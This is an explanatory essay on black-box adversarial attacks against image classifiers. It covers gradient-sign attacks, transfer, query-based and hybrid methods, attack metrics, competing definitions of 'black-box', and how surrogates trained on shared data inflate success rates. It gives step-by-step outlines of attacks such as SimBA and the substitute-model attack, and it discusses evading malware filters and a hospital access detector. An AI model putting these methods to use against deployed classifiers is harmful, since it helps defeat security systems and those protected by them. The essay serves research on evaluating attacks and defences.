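# What Counts as a Black-Box Adversarial Attack

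## How attacks work without access to the model

An adversarial attack deliberately changes an input, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Researchers call an attack *white-box* when the attacker can read everything inside the model and *black-box* when the attacker can't. They agree much less on what a black-box attacker may have, such as training data similar to the model's or detailed answers from it, and published success rates depend heavily on this. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes these attacks as evasion, meaning that the attacker alters only the inputs to a finished model and doesn't interfere with its training.

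An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and computes one score per class. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. Nearly all the numbers below come from three datasets: MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits, ten classes), CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour images, ten classes) and ImageNet (ordinary photographs, a thousand classes in the version attack papers use).

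Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its true class and $f(x)$ the label the classifier predicts. An adversarial example is an altered image $x' = x + \delta$ that still looks like $x$ to a person but is misclassified, so $f(x') \neq y$. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint an example in which a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change people can't see.

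The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. Most papers measure size with the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. A common setting for ImageNet is $\epsilon = 16/255$. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 16.

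An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, $f(x') \ne y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the class $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder.

### Following the gradient

A network learns by reducing a loss, a number $L(\theta, x, y)$ that is large when the network with parameters $\theta$ gives the true class $y$ a low probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and nudges them downhill. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the calculation around. They held the parameters fixed, took the gradient with respect to the pixels, and went uphill:

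$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For each pixel value, the sign of the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The method uses only this sign and moves every value by exactly $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed, in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target class $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss on $t$.

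Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough using a linear model, which multiplies the input by a weight vector $w$. Adding $\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the input raises the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ the average size of a weight. The change to each value has a small effect, but all the changes push the output in the same direction, so the total effect grows with $n$ even though the budget $\epsilon$ stays the same. A 224×224 colour image has about 150,000 values. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though with a large budget of a quarter of the pixel range.

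Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions to the output cancel out on average. The attack therefore works almost entirely because the attacker knows which direction to change the input.

Deep networks aren't linear, so one big step can overshoot. Attacks usually take many small steps instead, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping the result to stay within the perturbation budget. This iterated version almost always succeeds against an undefended model. In the ImageNet tests of *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), a white-box attack of this kind fooled the classifier on 99.9% of images in 20 steps. The black-box attacks in the same test were allowed up to 10,000 queries per image.

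Computing the gradient $\nabla_x L$ means working backwards through every layer of the network, which requires the parameters. Someone who can only send pictures to a website can't compute it. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) traced how a white-box and a black-box attack moved across the same images, and they attributed the difference in effort to this lack of access. A black-box attacker has to estimate the direction that a white-box attacker can compute, so a black-box attack is mostly a method for finding a usable direction.

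### Transfer, query-based and hybrid attacks

An attacker who wants a model to give any other label to a dog photograph it labels correctly can work out how to change the image by using another model or the target's own answers. *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), accordingly sorts the methods into transfer attacks, query-based attacks, and hybrids that use both.

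In a **transfer attack**, the attacker downloads or trains a surrogate, a different classifier whose parameters the attacker can read. The attacker runs the ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate, taking perhaps ten small steps along its gradient, until the surrogate no longer classifies the picture as a dog. The attacker then sends the finished picture to the target and does not revise it based on the target's response.

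Transfer attacks rely on models built for the same task sharing weaknesses. Their success depends on the pair of models and on how carefully the attack's steps are chosen. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet-style images on one surrogate, the convolutional network ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255. The plain iterated attack fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time. The same images fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a transformer with a very different design, only 7.5% of the time.

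The plain attack overfits to ResNet-50 because it follows local peaks in the loss that other networks don't have. Much later work reduces this overfitting by averaging gradients, for instance over earlier steps (momentum) or over resized, shifted and otherwise distorted copies of the image. A recent method called OPS, which adds random perturbations to a range of such transformations, reached success rates of 98.8% on VGG-16 and 90.6% on ViT in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, using the same surrogate and budget.

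Those results are for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks have transferred much less often, at least with older methods. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) targeted the least likely class for each ImageNet image. Attacks made on the best single surrogate transferred 0.2% of the time, and attacking several surrogates at once raised that to 3.4%. The paper left out techniques for improving transfer that were already available in 2019, so these figures are low even for that year.

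A **query-based attack** needs no surrogate. The attacker sends the dog picture to the target and reads the answer: dog, 92%, say. One of the simplest versions, SimBA, goes on like this:

1. Pick a pattern of pixel changes at random from a fixed list and add a little of it to the picture.
2. Send the new picture. If the dog probability fell, keep the change.
3. If it didn't, subtract the pattern instead and try again.
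4. Repeat until some other class overtakes "dog" or the tries run out.

Each picture sent to the model, together with the answer it returns, counts as one query. Many query-based attacks rely less on trial and error and use their queries to estimate the gradient. An attacker who sees only the label needs a different kind of search. In all of these attacks, the attacker tests every step on the real target, so success doesn't depend on adversarial examples transferring from another model.

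The drawback of query-based attacks is the number of queries they need, since each one takes time, may cost money, and gives the target's owner another chance to notice. ZOO, which began the line of gradient-estimating attacks, used over two million queries per ImageNet image on average. A 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues cites methods that fool classifiers on many images in under 100 queries when the attack is untargeted and the classifier returns the probability of every class.

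A **hybrid attack** starts as a transfer attack and, if that fails, continues as a query-based one. In the 2019 version by Suya and colleagues, the attacker uses a group of surrogate models to make a candidate dog picture, then uses one query to check whether it fools the target. If it doesn't, the attacker starts the query-based search from the failed candidate, still measuring the perturbation budget from the clean photograph. The attacker can also use the target's answers to retrain the surrogates before the next image.

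The reasoning is that a picture which fools several similar models is probably already near the edge of the target's "dog" region, even if it hasn't crossed. The experiments bear this out, with limits. On MNIST the head start cut the cost of one query-based attack, AutoZOOM, from 1,610 queries per adversarial example to 282. Part of that saving comes from candidates that worked at once, but the rest were useful too: for at most 28 of the 1,000 digits was the clean image the better place to begin. On ImageNet, where hardly any candidates transferred, the saving was smaller, from 18,797 queries to 14,430 with an attack called NES. Against a CIFAR-10 model that its makers had trained to resist adversarial examples, ordinary surrogates gave almost no help (2,632 queries against 2,532), and the gain came back only when the surrogates had had similar training. (Other hybrids take gradient directions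 from the surrogate rather than starting points.)

### Success rate and query budget

Most claims about black-box attacks rest on two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack reaches its goal within its limits. For an untargeted attack on a set $A$ of images it is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i) \neq y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the target gets the altered image wrong and 0 if not. Careful papers remove the images that the target already got wrong before anyone touched them, as *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does. Otherwise the attack collects credit for the target's own mistakes.

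The query budget is the largest number of queries an attack may spend on one image before it counts as a failure. There is no standard value. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* allows 1,000, Suya and colleagues (2019) allowed 4,000 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 10,000 is common for ImageNet. A larger budget can raise an attack's success rate but cannot lower it. When Suya and colleagues doubled AutoZOOM's limit from 2,000 to 4,000, the same attack found 17.2% more adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 25.4% more on MNIST. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) avoids this problem by setting a very high limit and reporting the full distribution of query counts, which is more informative but harder to summarize.

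Abstracts tend to summarize an attack by its success rate and query count, such as "95% success in 1,000 queries". Even when the query and perturbation budgets are also stated, these figures leave out what the attacker had to work with. In their 2019 experiments, Suya and colleagues ran a targeted NES attack against a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned all ten probabilities, with a limit of 4,000 queries per image. It succeeded on 98.8% of images, using 1,091 queries per adversarial example. When they let the attacker start from candidates made on three small networks for the same task, the success rate rose to 99.8% and the query count fell to 340. The search method and target classifier were the same in both runs, but a reader who saw only the success rates and query counts would probably credit the improvement to a better search method.

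## Rival definitions of "black-box"

An attack can easily meet one published definition of "black-box" and fail the next, because researchers agree on little beyond the hidden parameters.

### Three readings

Under the loosest definition, an attack is black-box if the attacker has no access to the model's internals, whatever else the attacker may have. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) use a definition of this kind in *Beware the Black-Box*, where the trained parameters are secret and the attacker exploits other information, which may include the classifier's training dataset. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) similarly defines black-box attacks as those made without direct access to the internals. Papers differ on whether the architecture (the type and arrangement of the layers) counts as internal. Mahmood and colleagues hide it from the attacker, but much of the black-box literature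 doesn't, according to *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025).

A narrower definition requires that the attacker have access to the target only through its inputs and outputs, like a customer who sends a picture to an online service and gets back an answer. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* adopts this definition. An attacker who got the architecture from a former employee would not qualify, even though the parameters, and so most of the internals, would still be hidden, because the attacker learned about the target from something other than its interface. An attacker can still qualify while having general knowledge, such as which datasets people commonly train on.

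*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition on what the attacker knew beforehand. In its pure black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the target and no prior knowledge of it, including its training dataset, number of classes and class labels. The only assumption allowed is that the target can predict the correct label of the image under attack, without which nobody could measure whether the attack had worked.

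They wrote this definition for transfer attacks. When they extend their study to attackers who can query, they allow access but still rule out prior knowledge. They argue that queries still fit what they call the black-box paradigm because a predicted label doesn't reveal the architecture, the training data or the full list of classes.

The term "pure" was already in use. Mahmood and colleagues define a pure black-box attacker as one who can't query the target but has its training data, with the original labels. Their condition on data is the opposite of Jalwana and colleagues'. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a written-up keynote lecture, uses "purely black box" for any attacker who can't send inputs to the target.

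The closest thing to an official definition is in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), which the agency wrote partly to standardise the field's terms. The current edition, from March 2025, describes a black-box attacker as having "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all" about the system. The attacker may be able to query the model but has no other information about how the owner trained it. For evasion attacks, NIST specifies no prior knowledge of the architecture or the training data. This definition combines the interface reading with most of the ban on prior knowledge, but it doesn't mention the label list.

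Transfer attacks fit this definition awkwardly. NIST lists transferability among the methods for black-box settings, but describes the black-box evasion attacker as someone who queries the model. It discusses transfer under a separate heading.

### Gray-box, and one attacker with many names

Most researchers call the cases in between gray-box. NIST's examples are an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, one who knows the parameters but not the training data, and one who has data distributed identically to the training data. The second example is odd, because a gradient attack on a trained classifier needs the parameters but not the training set. For evasion, an attacker who has the parameters can do nearly everything a white-box attacker can.

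Jalwana and colleagues point out that in most published tests of transfer attacks, the surrogate and the target were trained on overlapping datasets. The papers call these attacks black-box, but they are gray-box under NIST's wording.

Even the same researchers don't always draw the line in the same place. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, describe an attacker's knowledge with four items:

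$$(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of features the classifier takes as input, $f$ the learning algorithm (not, as earlier, the predicted label) and $w$ the trained parameters. A hat means that the attacker has only a substitute for that item. A white-box attacker has all four. One of their gray-box attackers, written $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$, knows the features, collects data from a similar source, and trains a surrogate without knowing what kind of algorithm the target uses. A year later, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which Biggio and Roli co-wrote, described its own attacker with the same four symbols and called the attack black-box.

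The attacker in *Wild Patterns* may be able to get labels from the target, while the one in Demontis and colleagues can't query it at all. The notation describes only what the attacker knows, so it leaves out abilities such as querying.

Other papers use "gray-box" differently. In *DAFAR* (2021), which proposes a way to detect adversarial inputs, a gray-box attacker knows the classifier but not that a defence protects it. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) replaces the term with "restricted knowledge white-box", so an attack that uses partial knowledge of the model or its training process is not black-box.

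The confusion is easiest to see with an attacker who can't query the target but trains a surrogate on the same or similar training data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), another survey, gives a general definition of a black-box attack as one that assumes no knowledge about the model, but the first kind of black-box attacker it describes has access to the distribution of the target's training data. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), on training classifiers to resist attacks, formally defines a "non-interactive" black-box attacker, then acknowledges that the attackers in its experiments are slightly stronger than defined because they use the target's own training data. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) gives both black-box and "blind" attackers labelled data from the target's distribution, but lets only the black-box attacker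 query the target.

| Source | Name for an attacker with similar or identical training data and no queries |
|---|---|
| Demontis and colleagues | black-box |
| *Ensemble Adversarial Training* | non-interactive black-box |
| *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* | non-adaptive black-box |
| Mahmood and colleagues | pure black-box |
| *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* | blind, as opposed to black-box |
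| Biggio and Roli | gray-box |
| NIST | gray-box |
| *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* | restricted knowledge white-box |
| Jalwana and colleagues | a violation of the black-box assumption |

Goodfellow had already complained in 2018 that researchers used the term inconsistently, and asked them to state how much access they allow the attacker. His lecture lists the questions to answer under the title "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks". They cover whether the attacker knows the task (the possible inputs, the possible outputs and what counts as a serious error), whether the attacker knows the learning algorithm and its details, and whether the attacker can send test inputs and gets back probabilities or only a class. A paper that answers these questions gives readers nearly all the information they need, whatever it calls the attack.

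### The strict argument

The criticism by Jalwana and colleagues is still worth taking apart, because it is partly about the word and partly about something more important. Put as premises, it goes:

1. A black-box attack assumes no knowledge of the target model.
2. The target's training set and its list of labels are knowledge of the target model.
3. So an attack that uses either of them is not black-box.

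The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 has plenty of support in print. It is close to NIST's wording, and *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) describes a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the model before developing the attack. But no attacker fits the premise literally. Biggio and Roli made this point about attacks that other researchers had presented as needing no substantial knowledge of the target. Such an attacker, whom they label "zero-knowledge", still knows what task the classifier performs, as any user does, and must have some idea of which changes to an input could matter.

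Their example is a malware detector that runs a program and watches what it does. Inserting code that never executes can't affect this detector's decision, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the detector examines behaviour or the file itself may waste every attempt. With images, the attacker has even less to find out, because the inputs are known to be pixels. An attacker who knows the task also knows roughly what the training data looked like. For example, a network that tells animals apart was trained on pictures of those animals. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) likewise concludes that an attack would be impossible with no knowledge at all of the features, or of what changes to make to the input.

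Jalwana and colleagues partly concede this with the one assumption they permit. Assuming that the target can correctly label a picture of a tank means assuming part of its label list, because "tank" or something like it must be among its classes.

So premise 1 needs a qualification, perhaps "no knowledge of the target beyond what every user has". The argument then also needs a stronger premise 2, that the training set and the label list are beyond what every user has. For the label list this is often false, because the classifier gives its users labels. An attacker who can send varied pictures to a label-only service will collect much of the list, and an attacker with full-score access learns the number of classes by counting the scores in a single answer. A targeted attack can't begin until the attacker knows the name of one wrong class. The ban on knowing the labels therefore makes most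 sense for transfer attacks against a classifier whose outputs the attacker has never seen.

A training set is usually more private, but "knowing the training set" can mean several things. An attacker may know the general kind of data, as Biggio and Roli describe, be able to draw fresh examples from the same distribution, or hold the exact examples. An attacker may also hold the exact examples without knowing that the target was trained on them. Someone who downloads a free ImageNet classifier for convenience and uses it to attack an unknown service has no information about that service's training, even if the service's owner also happened to train on ImageNet.

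This matters for judging the experiments, because an experimenter who picks a surrogate and a target that share a dataset makes the attacker lucky every time. Jalwana and colleagues describe the help as inadvertent, and I think that is right in substance, because the shared data can raise the success rate even when premise 2 is false as a statement about what the attacker knows.

A more radical reply from defenders of the usual practice is to reject premise 1. On their view, "black-box" describes only the attacker's interface to the model, not what the attacker has read, downloaded or guessed. *BUZz* (2019), a paper on a defence for image classifiers, defines black-box attacks similarly. It says that if the owner keeps the parameters private, the attacker's next best option is to use the target as a black box, and that the attacker may also have the training data, which is often public.

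The reply is fair in that many researchers do use the word this way, but the choice of word doesn't change what an attack's success rate measures. If an attack succeeds largely because the surrogate was trained on the target's own data, its success rate applies to attackers who have such a surrogate.

### Four targets

Choosing among the three readings settles little when they are applied to particular systems. The examples come from the 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues.

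| Target | Internals hidden? | Interface only? | Pure setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in a secure enclave, unlimited queries | yes | yes | no, the attacker can query |
| Classifier trained on a known public dataset | yes | yes | no, the attacker knows the data |
| Malware filter the attacker can't query | yes | yes, unless the term requires queries | nearly, but the attacker knows both labels |
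| Face matcher that answers yes or no | yes | yes | no, the attacker can query and knows both answers |

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted. An attacker who owns a machine with a model running in its enclave can't extract the parameters, but can query the model as often as the hardware permits, with no fee or rate limit. If "black-box" refers to the attacker's interface to the model, this setting clearly qualifies. It also gives a query-based attacker nearly the best possible conditions.

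The definitions conflict over the classifier trained on a public dataset. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the same public images uses neither the classifier's internals nor any back channel, so the attack meets two of the definitions. Jalwana and colleagues would not count it as black-box, and NIST's wording would make it gray-box.

A definition by interface fits the malware filter badly. Suya and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to get a malicious program past a victim's filter and can't test anything on it first. The program reaches the filter as an input, but the attacker never sees an output. NIST's black-box evasion attacker can't operate here at all, because that attacker works by querying. The pure setting comes closest, although the attacker still knows that the filter sorts programs into malicious and harmless. It would be silly to rule out the attack for that reason,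 as it would be for the face matcher, whose only labels are "match" and "no match".

So all four targets count as black-box under the test of hidden internals, but none do under a literal reading of the pure setting. Neither definition distinguishes an attacker with unlimited queries from one with no queries.

### Sorting attacks by four assumptions

Suya and colleagues replaced the single word with four separate questions. Their survey sorts each attack by the answers:

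- **Query access.** Can the attacker query the target before sending the final adversarial input, or not?
- **Feedback.** Does each query return only the predicted label, the scores of the top $k$ classes (with $k$ smaller than the total number), or the scores of every class?
- **Quality of auxiliary data.** Does the data the attacker starts with have no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the target's training data?
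- **Quantity of auxiliary data.** Is there enough of it to train a useful model?

Suya and colleagues measure overlap between distributions of images or labels, so two sets of dog photographs can overlap completely without sharing a single file. The line between enough data and too little is vaguer. They suggest that an attacker could check whether a surrogate trained on the data comes within some chosen distance of the target's accuracy, but they don't specify the distance.

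The enclave and the face matcher look alike under most definitions, but now they differ. The enclave may return every score, while the face matcher returns only a label. The face matcher's attacker might also have a few photographs taken under the same conditions as the training pictures, which would be high-quality data, but too little of it.

Suya and colleagues treat pretrained models separately, because an attacker who downloads a finished classifier may have no training images. They record the quantity of data as zero, but judge the quality by the data the model's makers trained it on. If that data closely resembles the target's, the attacker benefits from the overlap without ever seeing an image. This rule covers the lucky ImageNet attacker, because the classification depends on the overlap and not on whether the attacker knew of it.

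The scheme's four questions omit whether the attacker knows the target's architecture, although Suya and colleagues note that identifying it can improve an attack's success. They also omit whether the attacker knows about the target's defences.

They sorted 164 attacks, 102 of them from major security and machine-learning conferences, by the attacker's data and query access. Three grades of overlap and two of quantity make six kinds of data. An attacker has either no queries or queries with one of three kinds of feedback, which makes four kinds of access. Twelve of the 24 combinations contained no attacks.

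The largest group of attacks assumed no queries and complete overlap, the combination that Jalwana and colleagues object to. Many others assumed an attacker with queries but no auxiliary data, who sees either every score or only the label. Only one attack in the collection explicitly dealt with top-k access, although commercial services commonly work that way. Clarifai, for instance, returned scores for at most 200 classes.

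All eight combinations of plentiful data with partial or no overlap were empty. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice. Attackers can gather many roughly similar images from the internet but can rarely sample from a private training distribution. For example, someone attacking a medical image classifier might have all of ImageNet but no medical scans.

An empty cell means that the survey, whose search ended in 2023, found nobody who had tried such attacks, not that they would fail. The 2025 experiments by Jalwana and colleagues, with surrogates trained on pictures scraped from the web, seem to belong in one of those cells. The counts do show that the published success rates come mostly from attackers with either no auxiliary data or very good data.

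### The case for generous assumptions

Researchers who assume a well-informed attacker usually do so because a defender may want to know how much damage an attack could do, and relying on the attacker's ignorance is risky. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* repeats the standard view in computer security that security by obscurity is ineffective. White-box tests rest on the same reasoning, and Biggio and Roli describe them as giving an empirical upper bound on the damage. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, considers an attacker who knows even the trained parameters unlikely in practice, but uses that attacker as a reference point for judging weaker ones.

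If the aim is an upper bound on an attacker's success, a white-box attack would be enough. A black-box attacker with the target's training data is neither the worst case nor a typical one.

Mahmood and colleagues argue that a classifier that withstands white-box attacks may still be vulnerable to black-box ones, unlike a system in cryptology. This can happen because of gradient masking, where a defence spoils the gradient that a white-box attack follows but doesn't fix the model's mistakes. The white-box attack then fails, but adversarial examples made on a surrogate may still work. Of the nine defences that Mahmood and colleagues tested against strong black-box attackers, seven improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence.

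Goodfellow notes that a classifier's measured accuracy under one attack is usually an upper bound on its real accuracy under attack, since a stronger attack could push accuracy lower. The measured damage is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with the same knowledge could do. It is an upper bound on the damage from weaker attackers only if the tested attack was close to the best available.

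With those reservations, generous assumptions about the attacker are sound practice when testing a defence. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* gave its attackers the target's training data, which the formal definition didn't grant them, but this erred on the side of caution because it made the test harder for the defence. In a paper that proposes a new attack, the same assumption raises the headline success rate, so a cautious author would leave it out or report results with and without it. Mahmood and colleagues do something similar, repeating their tests with the attacker holding 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 1% of the training data, so readers can use the results for the attacker most like the one they are worried about.

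The other defence is that the generous assumptions are often true. Public datasets exist, anyone can download a strong image classifier, and many owners build on both. Against such a target, a surrogate with complete overlap is realistic. But this defence has to be justified separately for each target. Suya and colleagues warn that good pretrained models are plentiful for images but may not be in other domains, especially security-critical ones. The attacker also needs a public model that resembles the target closely enough for the attack to transfer.

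Neither defence is enough to show that an attack is a practical threat. An upper bound shows that the danger is no greater than some figure, but not that a real attacker could reach it. To support the claim, a researcher has to name a kind of target for which attackers could obtain what the test gave them, or show that the attack still works without it. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they assume no knowledge of the system and use interfaces that are open to ordinary users. That reason doesn't apply to an attack that relies on the target's training data. Demontis and colleagues instead call an attacker with no query access the most realistic, so even a claim to realism depends on which system the author had in mind.

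Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give an example of the defence failing. It comes from a 2023 paper on fooling a hospital's system for detecting improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes extra record requests so that the one that matters doesn't look suspicious. The 2023 paper assumes white-box access to the detector, on the grounds that people can work out a model's internals through black-box queries. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get to query a security model that the IT department runs, and how the nurse would hide all those queries.

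The attacker also needs the hospital's access log. With the whole log, the attack hid the improper request 77% of the time and the covering requests 100% of the time. With partial knowledge, which Eykholt and colleagues set at 30% of a week's log (24,749 requests), those rates fell to 70% and 25%. They estimate that a physician who works seven days a week would see about 140 requests. Somebody in the IT department could supply the rest, but an insider with that much access could bypass the detector entirely.

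## Surrogates trained on the target's own data

Jalwana and colleagues reviewed the published tests of 18 techniques to support their criticism of overlapping datasets. The surrogate and target shared class labels in every test and shared training images in nearly every test. How much this overlap helps an attack depends on what the models share.

### Examples, distribution and labels

"The same data" can mean the same image files, images from the same kind of source, or images sorted into the same classes. Two networks trained on ImageNet share all three, but each would help an attack for a different reason.

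Models trained on the same data can learn the same accidental patterns. Suppose that most of the koala pictures in a training set happen to have a leafy branch in the top left corner. A network trained on them may treat leaf texture in that corner as evidence for "koala", and a second network trained on the same pictures probably will too. An attack that exploits this pattern on one model then works on the other. Koala pictures collected separately would have different accidental patterns.

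Two datasets drawn from the same distribution share its regularities, even if they have no files in common. For example, animal photographs on a picture-sharing site tend to show the animal in the middle, in focus and in daylight. If two people each download a thousand different photographs from the site, both sets will show those tendencies.

Labels matter because a classifier needs only the features that separate its own classes. It can tell koalas from trucks by little more than grey fur, but it also needs ears and noses to tell koalas from hundreds of other animals. The labels also limit which wrong answers a classifier can give. An untargeted attack often makes the surrogate mistake a picture for a closely related class, such as another breed of dog. If the target has no class for that breed, the same perturbation may not change its answer.

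Jalwana and colleagues argue more generally that no training set is large enough to fully describe natural images, because each image has so many values. Each set gives a network a partial description, and networks given the same description should form similar internal representations even if their parameters differ. The paper calls this a lemma, but it is better read as a hypothesis, because it is supported only by an informal argument and by maps of the image regions that most affect the outputs of networks with different class lists.

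Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, measure data overlap by counting files. If $\mathcal{D}_S$ is the surrogate's training set and $\mathcal{D}_V$ the target's, the overlap is

$$\frac{|\mathcal{D}_S \cap \mathcal{D}_V|}{\max(|\mathcal{D}_S|, |\mathcal{D}_V|)}$$

Two random halves of ImageNet share no images, but they overlap completely by the distribution measure that Suya and colleagues use. So a paper can truthfully report "no shared data" even when its attacker benefits from data drawn from the same source as the target's.

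### Learning from the target's answers

An attack published in 2017 seemed to remove the need for shared data altogether. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, presented it as the first practical attack on a remotely hosted network by someone who knows neither its internals nor its training data. The attacker sees only the label that the target gives to each input, and uses those labels to train a surrogate, which makes this a hybrid attack. For a classifier of handwritten digits it goes like this:

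1. Collect a few seed images, for instance ten of each digit.
2. Choose a network design that suits the task, such as a small convolutional network.
3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
5. Make a slightly altered copy of each image, add the copies to the set, and go back to step 3.
6. After about six rounds, run a white-box attack on the surrogate and send the results to the target.

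The copies in step 5 aren't random. If $S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds, the next set is

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's label for $x$, and $J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the gradient of the surrogate's score for that label with respect to the pixels. The step size $\lambda$ was usually 0.1, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The surrogate's output changes quickly in these directions, so the target's labels there are especially useful for locating the boundaries between classes. The surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate as long as its boundaries are close to the target's.

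For the main test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on them and returned only labels. They then attacked the network once using 150 images from the MNIST test set as seeds, and once using 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They used the drawn digits to check that the result didn't depend on the similarity between MNIST's training and test images.

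The surrogate built from MNIST seeds classified 81.2% of test digits correctly, and the one built from trackpad digits only 67%. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, nearly a third of the pixel range, the target misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples from the first surrogate and 78.72% of those from the second. Replacing MNIST seeds with trackpad digits therefore lowered the misclassification rate by about 5.5 percentage points, though some of that drop may have come from using 50 fewer seeds.

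Later papers disagree about whether this attack used the target's training data. *Back in Black*, a survey of black-box attacks (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), states that the original attack used 0.3% of it. That number is probably 150 divided by 50,000. But the 150 images came from the test set, which shares no images with the training set, so the true share was zero. Jalwana and colleagues list the same attack as having no data overlap, though they mark its labels as shared.

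The claim that the attack needs no knowledge of the training data is still slightly overstated for the MNIST seeds, which came from the same collection as the training images. In the survey by Suya and colleagues, they would count as a very small amount of the highest-quality data. The trackpad digits are a fairer test, and the attack worked almost as well with them. Even then, the attacker knew that the classes were the ten digits and that the target took small grey images as input.

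The attack also needs seeds that look roughly like real inputs. Papernot and colleagues tried querying the target with random noise, and their surrogates failed to learn. All the seeds in a second experiment, on German traffic signs, came from the dataset's own test images, so only the digit experiment tested seeds from elsewhere.

Labels from the target make up for much of the training data an attacker lacks. Richards and colleagues point out that each label carries some information about the entire training set, because the target learned its decision boundaries from that set. An attacker who can't query the target depends much more on already having the right data.

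### The adaptive version

In the adaptive black-box attack by Mahmood and colleagues, the attacker has both real training images and query access to the target. The attacker replaces the images' original labels with ones obtained by querying the target, then trains the surrogate on them. These labels include the target's mistakes and reflect any effect of a defence. The attacker then adds four rounds of synthetic images, made much as in the 2017 attack.

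The attackers hold between 1% and 100% of the training set. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, even the weakest attacker has 500 real examples. The strongest has every image the target was trained on, plus the target's output for each. The adaptive attack also usually replaces the single gradient step used in 2017 with an iterated method that uses momentum, which transfers better. Comparing the 2017 success rates with the adaptive ones therefore mixes the effect of more data with that of a better white-box attack.

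Mahmood and colleagues wanted to compare defences, so they report how many percentage points of accuracy a defence adds over an undefended network facing the same attack:

$$A_i = D_i - V$$

where $D_i$ is the accuracy of defence $i$ on adversarial examples and $V$ that of the undefended network. This says less about the attack than a plain success rate would, but it does allow a bound. The best gain on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, was 80.9 points against the attacker with all the data. No accuracy can exceed 100%, so the undefended network must have scored 19.1% or less.

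The attacker's share of the training data also changed which defences looked useful. Feature distillation, for example, uses a special form of JPEG compression to remove the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than an undefended network, and sometimes worse, against attackers with 75% of the training data or less, but it did 13.8 points better against the attacker with all of it.

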